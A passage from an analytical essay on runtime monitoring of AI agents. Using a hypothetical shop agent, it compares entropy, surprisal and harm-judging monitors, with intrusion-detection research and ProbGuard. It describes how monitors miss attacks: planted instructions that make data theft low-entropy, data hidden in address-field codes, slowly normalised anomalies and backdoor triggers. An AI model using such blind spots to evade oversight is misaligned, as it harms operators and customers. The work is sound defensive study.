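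The method has three steps:

1. The model answers the same question several times. Farquhar and colleagues used ten answers in their main tests.
2. A language model compares the answers and groups those that imply each other. As answers to "What is the capital of France?", "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" belong together.
3. The program adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and calculates the entropy of the totals.

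In symbols, for a question x, an answer s and a group of answers c:

P(c | x) = Σ P(s | x), summed over the answers s in group c

SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) log P(c | x), summed over the groups

The program then rescales the group probabilities to add up to 1. If the model's token probabilities aren't available, it can count the answers in each group instead. If seven of ten answers are Tuesday and three are Thursday, the semantic entropy is 0.88 bits.

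Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignored meaning. The method sometimes grouped answers incorrectly. For example, a model asked when a television service launched sometimes gave only the year and sometimes the full date, and the method treated these as different answers.

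### Does uncertainty predict when agents fail?

Those tests involved short answers to single questions. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested five models as research agents on each of three sets of difficult questions. One measure, the highest entropy at any step of a run, predicted wrong final answers with an average AUROC of about 0.66. Asking the agent to state its confidence at the last step worked better, with an average of 0.85.

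A version of semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.84 on the two models tested. However, it compared the final answers from eight complete runs of each task, so it couldn't have warned anyone before the model acted.

The signals predicted outcomes much less well during a run. Halfway through, none had an average AUROC above 0.60. Li, Yu and colleagues attribute this to agents changing direction. On one question set, 87 per cent of runs contained at least one detectable change, so uncertainty about an early line of search often had little to do with the final answer. On command-line coding tasks, where earlier actions have lasting effects, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through. The shop's agent may be more like a coding agent, because a refund also has lasting effects.

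In experiments with four models, however, Lin and colleagues found that stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline using only the step number. *From Sequence to Structure* (2026) reports that both stated confidence and the probability of the generated text failed to predict failure on long tasks. The riskiest steps in the failed runs were highly repetitive. Entropy can miss such steps because it is low when a model confidently repeats itself.

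Even when a monitor correctly predicts failure, pausing the agent may not help. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested this by returning to every step except the last in 1,864 recorded runs. They tried four kinds of help: a prompt to reflect, feedback from a critic, the next action from a stronger model, and advice based on past failures. They let the agent finish each time, which produced about 82,000 alternative endings.

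On their main set of tasks, a classifier using 14 uncertainty measures identified failing runs with an AUROC of up to 0.73 for one agent and 0.71 for another. But the measures were poor at showing where to intervene. For advice based on past failures, the best measure's ranking of the steps had a median correlation of only 0.15 with the actual benefit of giving the advice at each step. Helping at a random step could also ruin runs that would have succeeded, lowering their average score by up to 0.14 for one agent and 0.32 for the other, on a scale from 0 to 1.

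The team then trained a monitor on the measured benefits of intervening and limited how many successful runs it could disturb. The monitor raised task scores by an average of 7.8 percentage points over leaving the agents alone. Uncertainty is therefore useful for deciding when to help an agent, but pausing whenever entropy passes a threshold is a crude way to use it.

Li, Yu and colleagues also compared pausing with restarting. Agents that finished a run and restarted if their final confidence was low were more accurate than agents that paused to reflect during the run, and took a similar number of steps. Restarting suits research tasks, where a failed search does little damage, but it would not help a shop whose agent had already sent out its customers' details.

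### Acceptable variety and ignorance

Entropy can be high because the task is ambiguous or has several acceptable actions, which researchers call aleatoric uncertainty. It can also be high because the model lacks the knowledge to choose the right action, which they call epistemic uncertainty.

An ensemble, a set of models trained separately for the same job, can separate the two. Lin and colleagues give the standard formula:

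H(E[p(y | x, θ)]) = E[H(p(y | x, θ))] + I(y; θ | x)

Here x is the situation, y is the action, θ identifies a model in the ensemble, H is entropy and E is an average over the models. The left side is the entropy of the models' averaged prediction. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual predictions, which represents variety. The second term is the mutual information between the action and the choice of model. It represents ignorance and is zero when all the models make the same prediction.

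Suppose two models predict whether to offer a customer a refund or a replacement.

| Model A's probability of a refund | Model B's probability of a refund | Total entropy | Variety | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

The total is the same in every row, but in the first row both models treat the options as equally good, while in the last row each is certain and they disagree. The ignorance term also equals the expected Bayesian surprise from seeing the action, for an observer who is unsure which model to believe.

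Lin and colleagues recommend different responses to the two kinds of uncertainty. If a request is ambiguous, the model should ask the user to clarify it. If the model is missing a fact, it should look it up or hand the decision to someone else. Lin and colleagues also explain that the two kinds are hard to separate in practice, because the formula measures ignorance by how much several models' answers differ, and a deployed language model is usually a single model. The ignorance term is then zero, and the formula counts all the uncertainty as variety, even when the model lacks knowledge.

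One way round this is to vary the request instead of the model. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) describes generating several clarified versions of a request and comparing the model's answers to them. If a customer with two orders writes "cancel my order", the clarified versions might name Monday's order and Thursday's order. If the model's answer to each version is certain, all the uncertainty comes from the ambiguous request. Any uncertainty that remains after clarification counts as ignorance.

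Separating the two seems to help predict mistakes. *MAQA* (2024) found that uncertainty scores predicted errors less accurately when questions had several correct answers. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that adding a signal for ambiguity consistently improved error prediction, even when the predictor already had every uncertainty measure in the study.

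The distinction between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is less clear for agents, because they can act to reduce their uncertainty. For example, an agent that gets a doubtful reading from an unreliable service can query it again, so noise that would be irreducible for a single answer becomes reducible. *Position* (2025), an opinion paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, argues that two numbers are too simple to describe uncertainty during an interactive task.

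### Entropy in the four shop cases

The table shows the shop agent's action entropy in bits, first with each customer record counted as a separate action and then with "open a record" counted as one action.

| Case | Records separate | Records grouped |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Opens one of 1,000 records | 9.97 | 0 |
| 2. Exports the table unasked | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3. Exports the table at the owner's request | 0.20 | 0.20 |
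| 4. Refunds a thief | 1.30 | 1.30 |

With separate records, entropy is highest for the harmless arbitrary choice and lowest for the exports, whether or not they were requested. A monitor that paused the agent whenever entropy exceeded 1 bit would interrupt it each time it opened a record, but not before it exported the customer table.

Grouping the records solves the problem with case 1. An ensemble would also solve it if every model agreed that any record would do, because all 9.97 bits would then count as variety. The refund to the thief would now have the highest score. Pausing there to ask for proof of purchase might well stop the thief, which is an advantage over surprisal. But honest customers at the same step would have to provide proof too.

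Grouping doesn't help with the export, because an action with a probability of 0.001 adds only about 0.01 bits to the entropy, however much harm it would do. If we replace the ensemble with the monitor's two hypotheses about the agent's aims, and give a probability of 0.001 to the aims having changed, the ignorance term is also tiny before the export, at only about 0.004 bits. Low entropy makes the export more suspicious once it happens, which is why subtracting entropy from surprisal worked in this case.

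### When a model is certain about something unfamiliar

An unfamiliar situation could lead an agent to do something harmful, so it would be useful if entropy rose whenever the agent met one. Many researchers have used the uncertainty of image classifiers to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that this confuses two questions. A classifier's uncertainty is about which of its known labels fits an image best, whereas OOD detection is meant to determine whether the image came from a different source than the training data. A classifier that knows only cats and dogs might confidently label an aeroplane as one of them.

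The first test used familiar but ambiguous images. Many photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection, contain objects from several categories. Classifiers trained on ImageNet were much more uncertain about these photographs than about other familiar ones. Their uncertainty distinguished the ambiguous photographs from images of entirely new categories with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

They also found new images that the classifiers labelled confidently. Performance on a set of striped textures was close to guessing. In a smaller demonstration, a network trained only on cars and trucks was equally confident when it labelled dogs as trucks and when it labelled real trucks.

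Other tests found similar failures. Li, Lu and colleagues tested 14 models on three collections of unfamiliar images, using thresholds that accepted 95 per cent of familiar images. When they measured uncertainty by the probability of the model's top label, an average of 66.5 per cent of the unfamiliar images passed as familiar. More than 60 per cent also passed when they used entropy. With a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, entropy missed 96 per cent of sentence pairs based on image captions and 83 per cent of those adapted from questions about Wikipedia.

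Entropy worked better with larger models. On a difficult set of new categories, it missed 82 per cent of images with ResNet-50, a standard network, but 45 per cent with a much larger model pretrained on data from across the internet. This suggests the figures may not apply to today's most capable models. But a better classifier can still be certain about an image that belongs to none of its categories.

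They object that the models in an ensemble agree more as they learn from more familiar data, and may also come to agree about things none of them has seen. They tested this on a classifier of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, using a mathematical approximation to a range of possible models rather than an actual ensemble. With more training data, the method got worse at detecting unfamiliar images, and its performance approached that of a single model. Bayesian surprise is also affected when beliefs harden in this way.

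An agent choosing from a fixed list of tools resembles these classifiers. Its action entropy measures how uncertain it is about which tool to use, and this may be low even when the request is unlike anything in its training.

### Catching mistakes instead of unfamiliar inputs

Defenders of uncertainty monitoring can reply that unfamiliar inputs matter only if they cause errors. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), Guérin, Delmas and colleagues argue that a runtime monitor should aim to catch the model's wrong predictions. When they brightened a set of test images, one classifier's accuracy fell from 94 to 80 per cent. A monitor that rejected all the brightened images as unfamiliar would mostly reject correct answers.

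They also simulated a perfect OOD detector. In most of their tests with new categories, it still missed more than 7 per cent of the classifier's errors, because the classifier also made mistakes on familiar images. The detector did worse with altered images and deliberate attacks. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) endorses their conclusion that OOD detection is at best a rough proxy for detecting errors.

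This is a good answer to Li, Lu and colleagues for ordinary mistakes. Semantic entropy can help predict wrong answers even if it can't detect unfamiliar questions. But it works only if the model is uncertain when it is wrong, and often it isn't.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.58, because the models had learned the misconceptions and repeated them confidently. Probes that read the models' activations scored between 0.77 and 0.92. *HACK* (2025) also found false answers with low semantic entropy, and more of them when the models sampled less randomly. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reported that the relationship between entropy and error reversed for questions about citations.

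A small trial with agents supports the same conclusion. In *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks*, Custers and Aslansefat (2026) monitored a team of agents that prepared insurance data, built a pricing model and checked the work. Their monitor converted token probabilities into an estimated chance that the whole job would succeed. When they deliberately corrupted the data, that estimate barely changed for any of the three language models they tested. The model with the highest estimate, 73 per cent, detected only 45 per cent of the corrupted datasets, while another, with an estimate of about 60 per cent, detected 90 per cent.

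### Misconduct without uncertainty

The case for flagging uncertainty because it predicts errors is much weaker for misconduct. An agent that follows planted instructions to steal data may do so without making any mistakes. Farquhar and colleagues explicitly exclude models that systematically mislead users or have learned dangerous behaviour from their training objectives, because they consider these problems to have different causes.

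There is little direct evidence on deliberate misconduct, but a simple calculation shows what to expect. Suppose planted instructions make the shop's agent export the customer table in some runs, and in the rest it reads the order as usual. If it exports the table half the time, its action entropy is 1 bit, and a monitor has a good chance of noticing. If it does so 16 per cent of the time, the entropy is 0.63 bits. At 99 per cent, the entropy is only 0.08 bits, below the 0.20 bits of normal behaviour. A monitor that tracks entropy is therefore most likely to miss the attacks that work most reliably.

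Uncertainty is also harder to measure when an agent reasons in writing before it acts. The agent may decide on the export in its reasoning, after which it is nearly certain to write the corresponding tool call. Entropy measured just before the call would then be low, even if the agent could easily have reasoned its way to a different action. To detect that uncertainty, the monitor would have to make the agent repeat its reasoning several times at each step, which would take considerably more compute.

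Low entropy is also a poor reason to exempt an action from other checks. To save money, a shop might have a person review only the actions the agent is uncertain about. That person would see many borderline refunds, but not an export by an agent that an attacker fully controlled.

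## The case against surprise: judge the harm directly

A monitor that tracks surprisal, contrast or Bayesian surprise misses the shop's refund to a thief. One that tracks entropy catches it, but only by also stopping honest customers at the same step. Critics of anomaly detection would expect this, because an action's probability doesn't determine how much damage it does. They think a monitor should look for harm directly.

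Computer security has decades of experience with both anomaly detectors and signature-based detectors, which look for the marks of known attacks.

### Unusual traffic and attacks

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson made the best-known case against anomaly detection in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). The paper won a major security conference's "Test of Time" award ten years later, according to Corelight (2020), the company they helped found. They wanted to know why so few organisations used machine learning to detect intrusions when it worked well for recommending products and filtering spam.

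Part of their answer is that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to what it has seen than at finding something new. A spam filter learns from examples of both spam and ordinary mail. An anomaly detector usually has examples only of normal activity. Those examples are enough only in a "closed world", where they cover everything normal.

They also describe a "semantic gap" between reporting that something is unusual and telling an operator what it means. Data theft and a backup to a new server can both appear as large transfers to an unfamiliar address. Which transfers are acceptable depends partly on the organisation's policy, which the detector can't learn from traffic alone.

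Errors also have worse consequences in security. A shopper can ignore a poor recommendation, but an analyst has to investigate a false alarm, and one missed intrusion can do serious damage. False alarms are hard to avoid because normal traffic varies so much. Even on a single network, the volume of data, the length of connections and the mix of applications can change greatly within hours.

An AI agent's harmless behaviour also varies, since its owner keeps giving it new tasks. But the semantic gap should be narrower for agents, because an agent's log contains the user's request and the tool call in readable form, while a network detector may receive only addresses and byte counts. This makes it easier to judge harm directly than it was in 2010.

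Later assessments mostly agree that research on anomaly detection has had little effect on practice. Husák, Manoj and Kumar (2024), in *Machine Learning in Intrusion Detection*, write that the situation Sommer and Paxson described seems unchanged. They searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found that most projects in the field could process only prepared datasets, not live traffic. They also note that an operator can learn from a signature match which attack has occurred and how to respond, while an anomaly needs further analysis, usually by a person. *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (2026) likewise reports that rules still dominate intrusion detection on individual computers.

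In *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Zhao and Hassan (2026) rebuilt five detectors that look for suspicious connections between computers. They replayed 18 combinations of detector and dataset, and none could raise an alert as events arrived, which is the basic requirement for a runtime monitor. They also tested whether an attacker could hide by adding false connections to the network. In three of the eight cases where a detector had caught anything, adding two connections hid every attack it had caught.

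However, "seldom deployed" is now too strong a description of anomaly detection as a whole. Husák and colleagues name three commercial products that use it, though mostly alongside conventional intrusion detection. Respondents to SANS's *2025 Detection and Response Survey* still widely regarded tools that analyse behaviour as effective, but rated them below tools that monitor individual computers. Security teams seem to use anomalies as one source of leads among several.

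### Ten harmful actions in a million

Even a monitor with a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms if harmful actions are rare. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor catches 90 per cent of the harmful actions and flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones:

true alarms = 10 × 0.9 = 9

false alarms = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Only 9 of about 1,009 alarms, or 0.9 per cent, are true. For half of all alarms to be true, the monitor could raise only 9 false alarms a day. Its false-alarm rate would have to be 9/999,990, or about 0.0009 per cent, which is about 110 times lower than the original rate.

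Even if the monitor caught all 10 harmful actions, the share of alarms that are true would rise only from 0.9 to 1.0 per cent.

Overlooking this is the base-rate fallacy, which Axelsson (2000) applied to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. Axelsson imagined a small office whose computers produce a million log entries a day, 20 of them from two intrusions. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 harmless entries, 66 per cent of a detector's alarms would be correct if it caught all 20 intrusion entries, and 58 per cent if it caught 70 per cent of them.

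Axelsson wanted at least half the alarms to be true because operators learn to ignore a system that is usually wrong. There were no experiments on this in intrusion detection, but evidence from places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most operators would stop trusting the alarms even if half were true. The limit may be different for people supervising AI agents, but few would keep reading carefully if 99 alarms in 100 were false.

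Axelsson compared published detectors with this target. The results he classed as anomaly detection had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high, while the best signature-based detector came close to the target. A statistical model that learned only from normal sequences of a computer's internal operations also came close, so this approach did not always fail. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) still cites the base-rate problem as a reason why high accuracy on individual connections isn't enough.

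The same arithmetic applies to a monitor that judges harm. Anthropic's two-stage monitor, for example, has a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent, so it would raise about 4,000 false alarms in a million harmless actions. Base rates alone are therefore not a reason to judge harm instead of measuring surprise.

A monitor that flags harmful actions because they are surprising must also flag every harmless action that looks at least as surprising, which sets a minimum on its false-alarm rate. In the shop, requested and unrequested exports score the same unless the monitor reads the request. If it doesn't, and the owner requests 20 exports for every unauthorised one, 20 out of 21 export alarms will be false, however accurate the monitor's probabilities are. A judge that reads the request can raise fewer false alarms.

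### Improbable events that surprise nobody

Philosophers have questioned whether improbability explains even surprise, let alone danger. In *What Makes Something Surprising?*, Baras and Na'aman ask when the facts merit surprise, rather than when people happen to feel it. Nobody would predict that a tree has exactly 10,581 leaves, but it isn't surprising if it does.

Their main examples are variations on a lottery win. John and Lisa Robinson win $533 million at odds of 292 million to one. A stranger has no reason to be surprised, because some ticket had to win and the Robinsons mean nothing to the stranger. Baras and Na'aman then change the story in four ways:

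- The Robinsons are the observer's close friends, so the win has personal significance.
- They had promised the money to research that then produces a COVID-19 vaccine, so it has moral significance.
- Nostradamus had predicted the win centuries earlier, so it gives the observer a reason to revise important beliefs.
- They won on their 53rd anniversary with the 533rd ticket they had ever bought, filled out at 5:33 p.m., so the facts form a striking pattern.

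The win is now surprising in each case, although the Robinsons' ticket was no less likely to win. Baras and Na'aman conclude that a fact merits surprise to the extent that it is both unexpected and significant to the observer.

Statistical measures can reproduce part of this. Bayesian surprise responds to something like the Nostradamus case, because the prediction changes the observer's beliefs, and a short description length can pick out the repeated 5s and 3s. But neither measure can account for friendship or the value of a vaccine unless someone supplies information about what matters.

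An obvious objection is that the Robinsons' friends are happier than strangers but no more surprised. Baras and Na'aman reply that surprise is an emotion, and that it would be odd to feel it intensely about the number of leaves on a tree. This is plausible for people, but a monitor's score isn't an emotion, so the argument doesn't show that surprisal is a bad definition for engineering. It does show why a monitor that imitates only the statistical side of human surprise will lack something people use to decide what deserves attention.

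To use the account, a monitor would need to know how much each action matters compared with what the agent might have done instead. Baras and Na'aman show why the comparison is needed with the example of someone who buys most of the tickets in a 1,000-ticket lottery and wins with number 822. Nobody expected that number, and the prize is significant, but any of the person's other tickets would have won the same prize. Similarly, when the shop makes an arbitrary choice of customer record, opening one matters no more than opening another. Exporting the whole table, however, is far more serious than reading an order.

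The monitor would also need to distinguish good outcomes from bad ones, since good outcomes such as winning the lottery can be significant too. It would also need a way to combine significance with unexpectedness. Baras and Na'aman don't give one, and they find it hard to say whether winning €1,000 in a million-ticket lottery is more surprising than winning €1 million in a thousand-ticket lottery.

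A designer could use expected cost to decide which exports to stop. If a harmful export would cost the shop £100,000 and there is a 1 per cent chance that this export is harmful, letting it through has an expected cost of £1,000, so stopping it is worthwhile if the interruption costs less than that. The export's improbability can help the designer estimate the 1 per cent, but it has no other role in the calculation. A theft costs the shop the same amount whether or not it was expected, even though, on Baras and Na'aman's account, only an unexpected theft merits surprise.

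### Reading the action or checking it against rules

One way to judge harm is to give a language model the agent's proposed tool call, some context such as the user's request, and a description of what to block. The model returns a verdict or a score. Anthropic's monitor works this way.

A judge that sees the owner's request can allow the requested export and block the unrequested one. It can also dismiss the opening of an arbitrary customer record. The refund to the thief is harder to catch, because a judge that sees only a plausible story has no more reason to object than the agent had. It would need further evidence, such as a courier's photograph of the delivered parcel or a history of similar claims.

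*Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) treats the criticisms by Sommer and Paxson and by Axelsson as reasons to develop detectors that look up relevant information and reason about it. But as the title suggests, an attacker may corrupt the information these detectors look up or plant instructions in the material they read.

Explicit rules avoid some of these problems. A shop might forbid its agent to export the customer table without the owner's approval, or to refund more than £200 without a person's consent. Ordinary software can check such rules quickly, give the same answer every time and report which rule the agent broke. AgentSpec and GuardAgent, two systems described in the ProbGuard paper below, check an agent's actions against rules like these. ShieldAgent also estimates how relevant each rule is in the circumstances.

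The difficulty is writing rules that cover more than the cases their author had in mind. In the shop, a rule against exporting the table wouldn't stop the agent from copying the records one at a time. In *How It's Made*, Teuwen, Zambon and Allodi (2026) had 60 students and security professionals write rules to detect four kinds of network attack. The participants produced 3,146 valid rules, but had trouble making them work beyond the available tests. Experience made little difference to the rules' quality.

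A likelihood ratio with a harmful rival model falls between measuring surprise and judging harm directly, because it uses probabilities but also requires someone to describe harmful behaviour.

### Estimating where a run is heading

Judges and rules usually assess the current action. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025; later revised for a 2026 conference) estimates whether the agent will reach an unsafe state later. In the paper's example, a household robot turns on a stove and then leaves the kitchen to fetch a parcel. Neither action is dangerous by itself, but leaving the stove unattended for more than ten minutes is dangerous.

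The system works in four steps:

1. Experts choose true-or-false statements that describe the situation, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". Each combination of answers is a state, and the experts mark some states as unsafe.
2. The program records sample runs and counts how often the agent moves from each state to each other state.
3. It turns the counts into a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one.
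4. During a new run, it uses the chain to calculate the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state. If this falls below a threshold θ, the monitor intervenes.

In the third step, the program can add 1 to the count of every possible move, so that a move missing from a small sample doesn't get a probability of zero. The estimated probability of moving from state i to state j is then

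P(j | i) = (nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ)

where nᵢⱼ is the number of recorded moves from i to j, nᵢ is the number of moves from i to any state, and kᵢ is the number of states that can follow i.

For the shop, the unsafe state might be "customer data has left the company". Suppose the agent exports the table to a local file in 1 per cent of runs, and 20 per cent of those runs end with the file leaving the company. The probability of staying safe is 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.998 at the start of a run and 0.8 once the file exists. With θ at 0.9, the monitor would intervene after the export but before the agent sent the file. It would not intervene after an equally rare action that never led to the unsafe state.

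Unfamiliarity still has some influence through the added counts. Suppose four states can follow a certain state, including an unsafe one, but the sample contains only one move from that starting state, to a safe state. The formula gives the unsafe state a probability of (0 + 1)/(1 + 4) = 0.2. The monitor would intervene at θ = 0.9 mainly because the sample contains so few moves from the starting state.

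Wang, Wei and colleagues first tested ProbGuard in a driving simulator, whose software used neural networks and hand-written code, not a language model. They used 30 recorded runs for each scenario. ProbGuard gave a warning before the violation in all seven scenarios where the car broke a traffic law or crashed. With θ at 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe runs and gave up to 15.84 seconds of warning. In three of the scenarios, however, it gave less than a second.

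Raising θ gave earlier warnings, but the false-alarm rate rose to 75 per cent at 0.5. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at 0.7, but at that setting the monitor flagged every safe run, so it cannot distinguish safe driving from unsafe driving.

The second test used a simulated household agent running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The monitor could either stop the agent or add a warning to its prompt and let it reconsider.

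| Intervention | Threshold θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping the agent at θ = 0.9 prevented most of the harm, but at least 87 per cent of runs then ended with neither an unsafe outcome nor a completed task. Warning the agent instead preserved much more of its usefulness. But a warning works only if the agent heeds it, and an agent following an attacker's instructions might ignore it.

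The estimates also depend on the states the experts choose. If the experts leave out something important, such as whether a customer has made several similar claims, the chain treats different situations as the same, and more runs would not correct this. The 30 runs were also too few for the formal accuracy guarantees that Wang, Wei and colleagues discuss, which would have required between 530 and about 100,000 runs for the household tasks.

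### Harms that nobody described

The main reply in defence of surprise is that a monitor that looks for harm needs a description of harm. Tests reviewed by Axelsson support this, since signature-based detectors caught a much smaller share of the attacks that were new to them. Axelsson criticised anomaly detectors but left open whether new kinds of intrusion could be detected without them. ProbGuard has the same limitation as signature-based detectors. If its experts never mark "supplier contracts deleted" as unsafe, it can calculate the probability of every listed danger correctly and still let the agent delete the contracts.

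The reply is weaker against language models, because they can apply a broad description to cases that nobody listed. A judge told to block "anything that would seriously damage the business" would probably recognise the deletion of supplier contracts, even without an example of that mistake.

But some harmful actions don't look harmful to a reader. Suppose the shop's agent starts adding short codes to customers' address fields, and an attacker uses the codes to smuggle out data. Each edit might look like a delivery note, so a judge might not flag it. A model of normal behaviour could still flag the codes as unusual, even if nobody knew what they were for.

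Surprise has a matching weakness, because an attacker can try to make harmful behaviour normal. Axelsson mentions that someone could gradually teach an anomaly detector to accept illegitimate activity. If the monitor keeps learning from recent runs, an attacker who adds one code a day could eventually make the codes unsurprising.

### Using surprise to choose what a judge reads

A monitor can combine the two approaches by selecting surprising actions and having a judge decide which of them are harmful. Axelsson cites proposals from 1988 to catch a wider range of violations by combining anomaly detection with signatures. Running one detector after the other, as Anthropic's two-stage monitor does, reduces false alarms instead.

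This suits what anomaly detectors do best. *GESR* (2026), which presents an anomaly detector for computer networks, argues that a detector needs to pick out a few suspicious computers without overwhelming analysts with false alerts. The paper evaluates its detector by how well it ranks computers when few false alarms are allowed. A detector that filters actions for a language-model judge can tolerate more errors than one that alerts a person, because the model can read a thousand actions a day without tiring.

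The table uses the same million daily actions, 10 of them harmful. As before, the surprise score catches 90 per cent of the harmful actions and flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. The judge is assumed to recognise 90 per cent of the harmful actions it reads and to mistake 1 per cent of the harmless ones for harmful. These rates are illustrative, not measured. The last two rows each change one assumption.

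| Design | Actions the judge reads | Harmful actions caught | False alarms | True alarms as a share of all alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise alone | 0 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Judge alone | 1,000,000 | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| Surprise, then judge | 1,009 | 8.1 | 10 | 45% |
| Surprise, then a judge that condemns 10% of the harmless actions it reads | 1,009 | 8.1 | 100 | 7.5% |
| Surprise that catches only 30% of harm, then judge | 1,003 | 2.7 | 10 | 21% |

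Combining the two brings the share of true alarms close to half but misses about one more harmful action a day. The judge reads only about 0.1 per cent of all actions, so the shop could use a slower and more capable model. The judge alone would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.001 per cent to match this result.

The third row is based on the optimistic assumption that the judge's error rates are the same for surprising actions as for ordinary ones. The filter selects the oddest harmless actions, which may be harder for the judge to recognise as harmless. If the judge's false-alarm rate on them is 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the share of alarms that are true falls to 7.5 per cent (fourth row).

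The last row shows a more serious problem. The judge never checks anything the filter passes as normal, which was also a problem with the perplexity filter in front of Llama Guard. If most harmful actions look ordinary, like the refund to the thief, the combined system misses most of them. The operator might not notice, because the alarms are fairly reliable, with 21 per cent of them true.

Checking a random sample of the remaining actions would do little to fix this. Suppose the filter misses one harmful action a day and the judge reads 1 per cent of the actions the filter didn't flag. The judge would catch a missed harmful action about once every 110 days and add about 100 false alarms a day.

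A better solution is to send some actions to the judge because of what they could do, however ordinary they look. Baras and Na'aman's idea of significance is useful to a designer here. The shop could require a judgement on every export, refund and deletion. If 20,000 of the million daily actions were refunds, the judge would have to read 20,000 more actions a day and, at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, would raise about 200 more false alarms. Exempting refunds of £200 or less would reduce both numbers.

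The combined design also needs a way to handle harms the judge doesn't recognise. If the filter flags the strange codes in the address fields and the judge dismisses them because they match no known harm, the system loses the main advantage of surprise. The judge could instead return "unclear" when it can't explain why the agent took an action, and pass the case to a person. If it did this for 2 per cent of the 1,009 actions it read, a person would have about 20 more cases to review each day.

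## Whose expectations the monitor should use

A judge that reads the owner's request can tell a requested export from a theft. A surprise score can also distinguish them if its probabilities take the request into account. The scores for the shop's export are mostly based on the assumption that a normal agent performs such an export one time in 1,000, and they change if the monitor uses different probabilities.

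Suppose someone has altered the agent's aims, so that it now exports the customer table with probability 0.90, reads the order with probability 0.09 and replies with probability 0.01. The table shows the scores for an export when the reference distribution is the altered agent's and when it is a normal agent's.

| Measure | Altered agent's probabilities | Normal agent's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
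| Surprisal, in bits | 0.15 | 9.97 |
| Expectation contrast | 0 | 0.98 |
| Bayesian surprise, in bits | about 0 | 2.41 |
| Predictive entropy, in bits | 0.52 | 0.20 |

The first three measures pick out the export only if the monitor uses the normal agent's probabilities. The altered agent's entropy is a little higher than the normal agent's, but it would fall below it if the altered agent became almost certain to export.

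A monitor could take its reference distribution from the agent's own model, a separate model, a record of healthy runs, or the user's instructions. The next table gives the export's surprisal in bits under each. The figures rest on three assumptions: planted instructions raise the export's probability to 0.90, the owner's request raises it to 0.95, and the separate model is healthy but no better than the agent at resisting planted text.

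| Reference | Altered aims | Planted instructions | Owner's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own model | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| A separate model that reads everything the agent reads | 9.97 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| A record of healthy runs | 9.97 | 9.97 | 9.97 |
| A separate model that reads only the user's instructions | 9.97 | 9.97 | 0.07 |

Only the last reference gives both thefts a high score and the requested export a low one, though it causes false alarms elsewhere.

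### Why the agent's own probabilities are a weak test of its aims

An agent's average surprisal under its own probabilities equals its entropy, whatever its aims are. If the monitor uses a normal agent's probabilities instead, the average rises by the KL divergence of the agent's behaviour from normal, as in the formula from Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem. The altered agent's actions average 0.52 bits of surprisal under its own probabilities and 9.02 bits under a normal agent's. Reading the order has a surprisal of 3.47 bits under the altered agent's probabilities, so a monitor using them would rank that harmless action as more suspicious than the theft.

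Training can produce this kind of confidence. *TuneShift-KD* (2026) notes that fine-tuning often concentrates a model's probability on outputs related to the new training and lowers its entropy. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes small models trained to answer questions correctly unless the prompt begins with a secret phrase, when they agree with whatever answer the user suggests. A working backdoor succeeds almost every time the phrase appears, while accuracy without the phrase stays at about 88 per cent. The planted answer has very low surprisal under a model that is almost certain to give it.

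The argument applies only to average surprisal, so misconduct that the agent rarely commits can still have high surprisal. If the altered agent exported the table at one step in 500, the export would score 8.97 bits by its own probabilities, as would any equally rare harmless action. An attack may also change the model's behavior without fully controlling it. If planted text raises the export's probability only to 0.05, the export scores 4.32 bits.

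The argument also doesn't apply to text the agent didn't write. Perplexity filters catch gibberish prompts because the attacker chose the words, and a tool result containing odd instructions might stand out in the same way. The agent's own probabilities are therefore more useful for checking its inputs than its actions.

### Scoring the agent with another model

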